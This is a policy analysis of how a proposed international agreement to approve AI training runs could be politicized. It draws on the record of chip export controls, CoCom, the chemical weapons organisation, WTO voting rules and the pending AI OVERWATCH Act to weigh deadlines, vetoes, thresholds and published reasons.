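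An export official can likewise measure a machine tool but has to judge what the factory will do with it. Better verification would establish more facts about an AI job, which should make politics easier to detect. If an inspector refused only one of two runs that matched in size, method and data, there would be few innocent explanations. Outsiders would need to see the files to make that comparison.

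Evasion would give officials back some of their discretion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a calculation that a developer could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP. An authority worried about this would have to decide which small jobs belonged together. That depends on the developer's intentions, and officials could easily be quicker to suspect one company than another.

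### A two-week job and a 90-day review

The Brazilian company has 1,000 H100 chips. Running at about 40% of its top speed, each chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 4 × 10¹⁷ for all 1,000. At that rate, 5 × 10²³ operations would take 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days.

If a review took the 90 days American law allows for an export licence, it would last six times as long as the job. For smaller runs, the ratio would be much higher.

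| Size of run | Time on 1,000 H100s | Length of a 90-day review compared with the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7 hours | 311 times as long |
| 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 14.5 days | 6.2 times as long |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3.1 times as long |

Even CoCom's first deadline of 18 days would be longer than the Brazilian job. A three-month wait for a machine tool is short compared with the years a factory can then use it. A training run ends soon after it begins, and developers often need several attempts. The draft lets the technical body approve a set of small changes beforehand, but a developer who needed a larger one might have to start again.

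Delay could therefore do a lot of damage to a competitor even if no inspector refused anything. If inspectors approved a rival's runs promptly and kept the Brazilian company waiting for 90 days, the rival could finish six runs of the same size before the Brazilian company started its own. The technical body may request any additional documentation, so it could keep asking reasonable questions about the data. The draft sets no deadline, so the company could not complain that the body had missed one.

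The company could still use its chips to run existing models while it waited. How far it fell behind would depend on the rest of the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a competitor who designed a run at the end of the 90 days could match the Brazilian model with about a quarter fewer operations. The draft would ban most of the research behind this progress, so the company would fall less far behind. A national approval system without such a ban would leave a delayed developer much worse off.

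Review need not take 90 days. Inspectors who are already at the data centre and have access to the code might check it against a list of techniques within days. But an AI authority could suffer from staff losses and personal review by senior officials, as BIS did in 2025. It would also have to compete with AI companies to hire people who understand training code.

### What stopping a job changes

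An AI authority could let the Brazilian training run begin after a quick check, test copies of the model during training, and stop the run if something looked wrong. An export authority can't take back a machine tool once it has shipped, so it has a stronger security reason for a long advance review. An unexplained three-month wait would therefore be stronger evidence of politics for an AI job than for a machine tool.

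But the power to stop a job also gives officials leverage for longer, because they can use it until the last day of training. An exporter has little more to fear over a sale once the goods have arrived. Under the draft, a pause lasts until the technical body "deems it safe for the training run to proceed". A company paused on day 13 would have used nearly all the computing time and have no finished model.

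The draft also allows for hardware that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely when it cannot verify compliance. Ansari warns that a centralized remote off switch creates geopolitical leverage that many states will not accept. The consensus rule would reduce this danger for the council's two members, since neither could switch off the other's chips without its consent, but together they could switch off chips in a country outside the council, such as Brazil.

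All this concerns training. The draft leaves companies mostly free to run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research by much. Models are far more capable now, and an authority might want to approve some inference too. It would then have to judge what people were using a model for, and stopping that use would cut off the model's users, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic did.

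### Mixed purposes and unannounced changes

Export officials can often find a lawful reason for a political decision because the American statute has several purposes. On paper, this weakness carries over only in part, because the draft agreement's only purpose is to prevent superintelligence. A Chinese inspector who refused the Brazilian run to protect a Chinese translation company would be acting outside that purpose, although Brazil would have trouble proving it.

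Politics could return through the lists that an authority consults. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that stop or slow down after a set amount of computing unless an authority renews their licence. The authority could refuse if the chip had moved to a prohibited jurisdiction, had links to a "disallowed actor" or fell under new export controls. Some of these grounds are unrelated to the job the chip is running. If the authority consulted the Entity List, a government that delayed additions to it during trade talks, as the United States did in 2026, would also be deciding whose chips kept running.

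Al Ramiah and colleagues also describe a simpler device, a fixed cap that stops any chip after a set number of operations. A cap leaves no room for mixing purposes, because it works the same way whoever owns the chip. But it would stop a cancer model and a weapons model at the same point, and governments would soon come under pressure to make exceptions.

Unannounced policy changes would probably be a bigger problem for AI jobs than for most exports. Suppliers to Huawei had to infer from a series of refusals that BIS had changed its approach. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower the size limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would last 30 days without the council's approval, twice as long as the Brazilian job. A new size limit would apply to everyone and be easy to see, but a change to the list of approved techniques could affect only one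 company if no other company uses that method. The draft does not require the technical body to publish the list or give notice before changing it.

Officials would also have many honest reasons to revise the rules, since AI methods change faster than machine tools do. This would weaken one of the main tests for politicization, which is whether a decision changed while the facts about risk stayed the same. In AI, some relevant fact will nearly always have changed, and officials could cite it whatever their motive.

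### Approvals in exchange for concessions

China had to use its control of rare earths to win back access to Nvidia's H20 chip, because it had no say over American licences. The draft would give China direct leverage over American AI jobs, because every run in the approval band would need a Chinese signature. The United States would have the same power over Chinese runs. The two governments have already bargained over export controls, so they would very likely be tempted to trade approvals too.

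The two governments would probably not bargain over single runs. A job on 1,000 chips uses about $31 million of chips at 2025 prices, which is small compared with the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter. Exemptions for whole activities, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, would be more valuable to bargain over. The head of the technical body may grant these unless one of the two governments objects. A country with a large car industry would concede a lot to get self-driving vehicles exempted, and the other government could demand a concession unrelated to AI in return for not objecting.

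The draft removes one motive that affected the chip licences. Unlike the US government with the H200, the authority would not earn more by approving more, because the council's members would pay for the system through fixed contributions. An AI authority that charged developers by the size of their runs would have that incentive.

### Orders aimed at one company

BIS normally makes rules for everyone, and a letter to a single company is an exception. Every workload approval decision would name a developer, so an official could favour or punish one company without a special instrument. The authority could also enforce its decision more easily. The June 2026 order relied on Anthropic to switch off its own models, whereas on monitored chips inspectors could see almost immediately whether a run had stopped.

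A politically motivated order that delays a model still in training would hurt customers less than Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable did, because nobody depends on the model yet. The harm would fall on the developer and on future users, who may never learn that an official delayed the product. Such an order is therefore also less likely to provoke the kind of protest that followed the order against Anthropic.

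The draft bans the largest training runs outright, so the leading AI companies could no longer train models of the size that made them prominent, and many requests in the approval band would come from universities and smaller firms. Small applicants can't easily call a senior official or hire a former one. Ansari warns that central control over computing could let established AI companies capture the regulator and could suppress academic and open-source research.

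### Inspectors from a competing country

A government usually has some reason to approve its own companies' exports, because they bring in jobs and tax revenue. A foreign inspector has no such reason to approve a training run, and the inspector's country may gain from a refusal if it has AI companies of its own. The temptation to abuse the approval process for commercial gain is therefore stronger than in American export licensing. CoCom is a closer comparison, because its members could hold up sales by one another's companies.

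CoCom's members also worried that the review process gave competitors useful information, and the draft would expose much more. Inspectors would see the complete training code, and the technical body would pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments. The draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of the facility and requires a log of who has seen the data, but inspectors could still remember a good idea. Some developers might prefer not to apply for this reason, and nobody would count those runs as refusals.

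Two things reduce the danger. If a run may use only approved techniques, its code should contain fewer valuable secrets. The National Academies' panel also found no evidence that the United States had used CoCom for unfair commercial advantage. But CoCom's members were allies, and the United States and China have more to gain from slowing each other down than those allies did.

### Exceptions for powerful states

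The United States had to persuade every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to get an exception for India. Under the draft agreement, two governments could jointly allow an exception for runs above the 10²⁴ limit, or amend the agreement itself, without a vote of the other parties.

Governments would probably make the first exceptions for their own armed forces and intelligence agencies. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already provides for lighter checks at facilities that matter for national security, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. They include this to make the agreement more acceptable, but concede that different treatment could undermine it if countries see it as unfair. Inspectors would still have to confirm that no dangerous training was happening at these facilities, but they could be less sure with less access.

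Rivalry would limit these exceptions somewhat. India's waiver did little harm to US security, at least directly, whereas a Chinese exception for very large runs could threaten it, and China would see an American exception the same way. Neither government would agree to the other's exception without getting a similar one. But matching exceptions would satisfy both and leave everyone else under the stricter rule. A country that objected could leave only after 12 months' notice, and it would have to give up its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable.

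### Two rivals with a veto

The draft lets members veto individual cases, as CoCom did, and includes rivals, as the Wassenaar Arrangement does. CoCom refused only about 2% of requests in the mid-1970s, but its members were allies who wanted to sell, so rivals would probably refuse more often.

The two governments might also restrain each other. If China blocked American runs to win a tariff dispute, American inspectors could block Chinese runs the next day. CoCom had no such balance in the mid-1970s, because the United States vetoed other members' requests freely and had none of its own refused. Retaliation works best when both sides have about as much to lose. A government that had fewer runs waiting, or that was content to see both countries' runs blocked, would lose little by refusing.

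This restraint would not help Brazil either, because Brazil would have no inspectors in American or Chinese data centres and nothing to withhold in return. If the CoCom pattern repeated, political refusals would fall mainly on countries without a veto.

Some designs would build the joint approval into the hardware, so that a large run could start only when every required government had signed it cryptographically. Ansari reports that no prototype exists and that nobody has settled what should happen when a government does not respond. If the run starts anyway, a government that needed more time loses its chance to refuse. If the run doesn't start, any government can block it as effectively by not answering as by refusing, and might later blame a shortage of staff.

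From MIRI's point of view, a deadlock over individual runs would be tolerable, since the result would be less training. A deadlock over the limits would be more dangerous. If training kept getting more efficient at the estimated rate, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce what previously took 9 × 10²⁴, more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. The draft's ban on research is meant to slow this, but the limit might still have to come down. Either government could block that, much as Russia has kept new items off Wassenaar's lists. The head of the technical body could lower the limit in an emergency, but it would go back up after 30 days unless both governments agreed to keep the change.

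## Rules that limit political decisions, and their record

Almost every political licensing decision so far has depended on an official who was free to decide otherwise. Legislators can limit that freedom by setting a number, a deadline or a voting rule in advance. Governments have tried most of these, for chips or in other fields, with mixed results.

### Numerical thresholds

A numerical limit protects well against favouritism, because a chip's speed does not depend on who buys it. But manufacturers can design chips to fall just below the limit. In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of chips that met two thresholds, one for processing performance and one of 600 gigabytes a second for the speed of the chip's connection to other chips. Nvidia's A100 ran at exactly 600. Nvidia cut the connection to 400 and sold the result to China as the A800, according to the Congressional Research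 Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Nvidia then slowed the H100 in the same way and called it the H800. Nvidia said that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of Banned-In-China A800* noted that Intel and AMD had reportedly followed similar strategies.

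All this was legal, but it defeated much of the rule's purpose. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under control. It also limited performance density, a chip's processing performance divided by its area. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains that without this limit, buyers could have linked many smaller chips into an equally powerful system. Nvidia announced three new chips for China the next month, and the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that the company was "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. One, the H20, scores 2,368 for processing performance, just below the 2,400 at which a stricter density limit starts. The rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20's memory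 speed was part of the reason officials stopped its sales in April 2025. BIS had to act again 12 months after setting the first limit and about 18 months after setting the second.

The thresholds did better against favouritism. SemiAnalysis pointed out that the 2023 limits also caught chips from Intel and AMD. BIS could apply them without judging any buyer. Politics can still influence where officials set a threshold, and a government can use that choice to favour a product without naming it. The January 2026 rule set the threshold at 21,000, and AMD's MI325X, one of the chips it let through, scores about 20,900.

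*The LLM Mirage* argues that computing power is the wrong thing to measure. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Somebody in China made a dataset for training models to recognise radar and missile parts on American destroyers. A limit aimed at the largest models would catch neither. The paper proposes defining dangerous systems by what they can do, and testing for that with regularly updated benchmarks. This could work for finished models, but an authority approving a training run has no model to test yet. Size also matters for some dangers, since the hacking abilities that alarmed officials in June 2026 appeared in one of the most advanced models rather than a small one.

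The same paper argues that these thresholds favour established companies, because they can pay for reporting, secure facilities and outside evaluators, and small laboratories often cannot. The size of this advantage depends on where the threshold is set. A run of 10²² FLOP, the draft agreement's lower threshold, takes one H100 about 7,000 hours. At $3 an hour that costs about $21,000, so the paperwork could easily cost more than the run.

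Developers could also design around a FLOP limit, much as Nvidia designed around a limit on connection speed. If the rule counted only training operations, a developer could have an existing model write better training data, then train a new model on it for less time. The run would comply, and the new model might be as capable as one trained over the limit.

### General permissions for low-risk classes

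Officials can also make fewer decisions by granting a general permission, which approves a whole class of low-risk cases at once so that nobody in that class has to apply. In 2023 BIS let exporters sell certain chips just below the new limits by notifying it instead of filing a full application. In April 2024 it split this exception in two, according to Publicnow (2024), so that some sales need a notification and others don't. Officials have no individual sales in the second group to delay or bargain over.

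The weakness is that nobody has a reason to look at the permission again. BIS also keeps a list of validated end users, foreign companies that can receive certain goods without individual licences. It left AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, on that list until December 2024, although the United States had by then been restricting such equipment for two years. The Congressional Research Service says AMEC's place on the list made several dual-use sales to China easier.

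Permissions for named companies also bring back some of the favouritism that permissions for classes avoid. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill on chip exports, would exempt "trusted" American companies from some licences when they install their own chips in countries not under an arms embargo. Most of its conditions concern security, such as checks on customers and a 10% cap on ownership from countries like China. But the standards must also favour chips from factories that support the revival of American manufacturing, which does not prevent theft or smuggling.

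A class of AI jobs should therefore depend on things inspectors can measure. An authority could permit all runs below 10²⁴ FLOP that use only listed techniques. The Brazilian company with its translation model would then notify the authority and start, and inspectors would confirm only the size and the code. Officials would still argue over which techniques to list, but each decision would affect every developer who uses that technique. A class based on purpose, such as "medical research", would work less well because inspectors would have to trust the applicant's description or judge it themselves.

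### Deadlines and what happens when they pass

A deadline does little unless the law also specifies what happens when officials miss it. Automatic approval puts the public at risk, because an overworked office will let some dangerous cases through, while automatic refusal harms applicants whose cases officials didn't decide in time. American licensing combines the two. A reviewing department that misses its 30-day deadline loses its say in the decision, but BIS can miss its own 90-day limit and leave the exporter waiting.

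When delay harms only the applicant, officials can easily use it for political ends. Chinese regulators never had to refuse Intel's bid for the chipmaker Tower, because their delay in reviewing it effectively ended the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The U.S. Senate bill contains both defaults. BIS would have to send Congress each proposed licence for a chip like the H200 and could issue it after 30 days if Congress did nothing. But until 14 days after the administration submitted a national AI strategy, BIS would have to refuse every application for such chips within one business day. This second default puts pressure on the right party, because an administration that wants to sell chips can end the refusals by submitting the strategy, a power that an exporter waiting for BIS lacks.

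There is a good case for approving AI jobs at the lower end of the range by default, since inspectors can pause a run they let start by mistake. If the authority had three days to object, the Brazilian company would lose at most three days on a job of about two weeks. The case is weaker for the largest runs, since someone might steal a dangerous model before inspectors noticed. For those runs, the authority could keep refusal by default but automatically refer every missed deadline to a higher body, so that someone is at least responsible for the delay.

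Officials can get around either deadline by refusing any application they have not finished reading, or by repeatedly asking questions to pause the clock. A useful deadline therefore needs a limit on how often they may pause it.

### Review by Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act is the main American attempt to put an outside check on chip licences. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, after Trump said he would allow H200 sales. The committee approved it on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*. That version would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for two years. For less powerful chips, the administration would have to give Congress 30 days' notice of each licence, or 60 during the summer recess, and Congress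 could block the sale by joint resolution.

Khawam explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) that Mast's committee took this procedure from the law on arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, but none has blocked a sale. The president can veto a resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

An informal practice has worked better. The State Department usually tells the committees about a sale weeks before the formal notice, and if a senior member places a hold, it generally waits and negotiates. But it doesn't have to, and in February 2025 the administration ignored a hold and went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel. Khawam doubts that a similar practice would develop for chips, because the bill is meant to restrain an administration that opposes the bill.

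The bill's certification requirement may matter more than the vote. Under the Senate version, BIS would have to certify that the government has no information suggesting that the buyer has supported or will support China's military, directly or indirectly. BIS could hardly have certified that for Tencent, which was already on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

Critics said the bill would replace one political reviewer with another. Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted present, told the committee that "Congress is not a good regulator", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. He wanted the review at the start of the application process, where it would cause less delay. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a complaint that the bill would restrict the president.

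Sacks was right about that, and it was the purpose of the bill. Issa's objection is harder to answer. Lobbyists can reach members of Congress at least as easily as they can reach an under secretary. In 2025 the Senate passed a bill to give American customers priority for chips, and Congress dropped it from the final defence package after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. Shortly before the vote on Mast's bill, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on it within two days. Two of the posts had the same typo, but nobody has shown who organised the attacks.

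Still, a second political reviewer is useful if its interests differ from the first's. A president in trade talks and a committee chair who distrusts China are unlikely to want the same favour from the same company. The larger gap is that Congress would see only the licences that BIS wanted to approve, and not the applications that BIS refused for political reasons or left unanswered.

As of 5 December 2026, the bill had not become law but was close. In July it was added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, with the Blackwell ban cut to 18 months. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) presented it as writing Trump's own policy into law, which was very different from Sacks's description. The defence bill then stalled until after the elections, while industry groups lobbied hard against its chip provisions, according to Roll Call's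 *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the chip measures in the defence bill.

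A 30-day review would be too slow for individual AI jobs, but a legislature could sensibly review the rules, the exceptions for powerful applicants, and a sample of past decisions.

### Written reasons and delayed publication

BIS has to justify its refusals much more fully than its approvals or delays, so officials can favour a buyer without defending the decision in writing. The Senate bill would partly correct this by making BIS send Congress the analysis behind each approval. An AI authority would need to record its reasons for approvals, refusals and delays.

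Publishing the reasons for a decision is harder. A training application could reveal a company's methods and product plans, and an explanation of why a run looked dangerous could help someone else build a dangerous model or hide one. These risks justify withholding technical details, but not how long each applicant waited or which legal ground officials used.

Delaying publication would help with the rest, since commercial secrets lose value quickly in such a fast-changing field. The chip licences that Mast's committee disclosed in November 2026 were six to eleven months old, recent enough for a Senate committee to call the commerce secretary who had overseen them. An AI authority could give the applicant its full reasons at once, let a cleared reviewer see the file, and publish a shorter account after a year. Dangerous methods would have to stay secret for longer.

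Better hardware might eventually reduce the conflict. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe chips that could prove how much computing a training run used, or which techniques, without exposing the developer's secrets. Outsiders could then compare two applicants without seeing either one's code. The chips would have to resist tampering by governments, and O'Gara and colleagues say this needs much more research.

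Officials can also stop publishing. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the controls in 2025, BIS had not issued its annual public report on trade with China since 2022.

### Inspectors who report and governments that decide

Written reasons are more useful if one group establishes the facts and another chooses the response. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, inspectors report what they find and member governments decide what to do about it. This arrangement has been very successful for routine work. By July 2023, the inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, a total of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

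Syria was a much harder test. From 2014 the organisation's fact-finding mission investigated reported attacks there, but governments had authorised it to say only whether chemical weapons were used, not who used them. A separate body, run jointly with the United Nations, could name the attacker. After it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017. Members of the chemical weapons organisation then voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let its own staff identify attackers. In 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in 2017, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights.

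Russia could end a mandate and delay the consequences of the inspectors' conclusions, but it could not stop the inspectors from reaching them. Separation also left some arguments about the facts unsettled. Two former inspectors publicly disputed how the organisation had reached its findings on an attack in the town of Douma, and Russia used their criticism.

Governments can also put pressure on the person in charge. In 2002 the United States persuaded members to dismiss the organisation's first director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. The United States accused him of mismanagement, while he said he was dismissed for trying to bring Iraq under inspection. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

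An AI authority could copy the useful part by having inspectors publish a finding before any government voted. If they reported that the Brazilian run met every rule and China still refused it, it would be clear that the refusal was China's own choice. The draft agreement does not separate these roles, because the same American and Chinese inspectors check a run and decide whether to approve it. To protect the findings, the agreement would also need to give the chief inspector a fixed term and make dismissal difficult.

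Chemical inspectors can test a soil sample for sarin, but AI inspectors have no comparable test for a model that hasn't been trained yet. The technical finding could cover a training run's size, code and data, along with test results from partly trained copies of the model. Any forecast beyond that would involve judgement, which governments would try to influence.

### Making it harder to block

Some treaties reverse the consensus rule, so that a decision goes ahead unless enough governments vote against it.

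| Decision | Votes needed to stop it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines | 1 of 48 governments | Objectors gave way on India in 2008 |
| A short-notice chemical weapons inspection | 31 of 41 council members | No government has ever requested one |
| A World Trade Organization dispute ruling | Every member, including the winner | Members have never rejected one |

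The inspection rule looks strong, but nobody knows how it would work in practice. Governments may fear that a rival would demand an inspection in return.

The World Trade Organization's experience is more informative. For more than 20 years, its reversed rule prevented losing governments from vetoing rulings against them. But members still appointed appeal judges by ordinary consensus, so any one government could veto an appointment. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the appeals body could no longer hear cases. A government that loses can now keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody will hear.

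With only two members, a majority to block would require both to object. The United States and China could then each approve their own runs over the other's objection, so neither would have much reason to trust the agreement. The rule needs more voters. On a five-member panel where three votes were needed to stop a run, China would have to persuade two others to block the Brazilian company. But if only China had good intelligence that the company was a front for a weapons programme, the run might go ahead anyway.

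That risk is more tolerable for small runs than for large ones. Governments could require a majority vote to block ordinary jobs and a unanimous vote to grant an exception above the upper limit. A single hostile government then couldn't stop routine work, but it could still veto the runs it fears most.

### Fixed rules age and discretion can be traded

Rules that leave less discretion go out of date sooner. Khawam would rather have Congress review sales of the most advanced chips than ban them, because a ban reflects the threats at the time it is written and can stay in place through inertia after those threats are gone. The arms sales law has lasted 50 years partly because it sets a procedure rather than an outcome, but that procedure has never stopped a sale.

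The Senate bill is meant to slow political changes without preventing technical ones. BIS could not change the bill's chip limits until 24 months after the national strategy. It would then need a majority vote of the interagency committee that reviews licences, and would have to consult Congress 30 days in advance. To address redesigned chips, the bill treats any chip first sold after 1 January 2026 more strictly than an older one of the same speed. Nvidia could still probably design a new chip with the H20's score and fast memory, which would need a licence and a notice to Congress but would escape the ban.

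The Asia Society says the debate is moving towards a sliding scale for chips, and suggests regular updates and a standing technical advisory process. A sliding scale could let China buy chips that are a set distance behind the best, so the limit would rise as the technology improves. For AI training, the limit would have to fall as methods improve.

Governments could agree in advance on a schedule for lowering the upper limit. If the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as the estimate in the draft agreement assumes, the limit could fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. Under this schedule, the limit would keep falling even if Washington and Beijing were deadlocked, and neither government could demand a concession for letting it fall.

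But the estimate might be wrong, particularly if the agreement's ban on research slowed progress. The Brazilian company's run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would be illegal after the first year even if it were still safe. Officials with discretion could allow it, and they could also ask Brazil for something in return.
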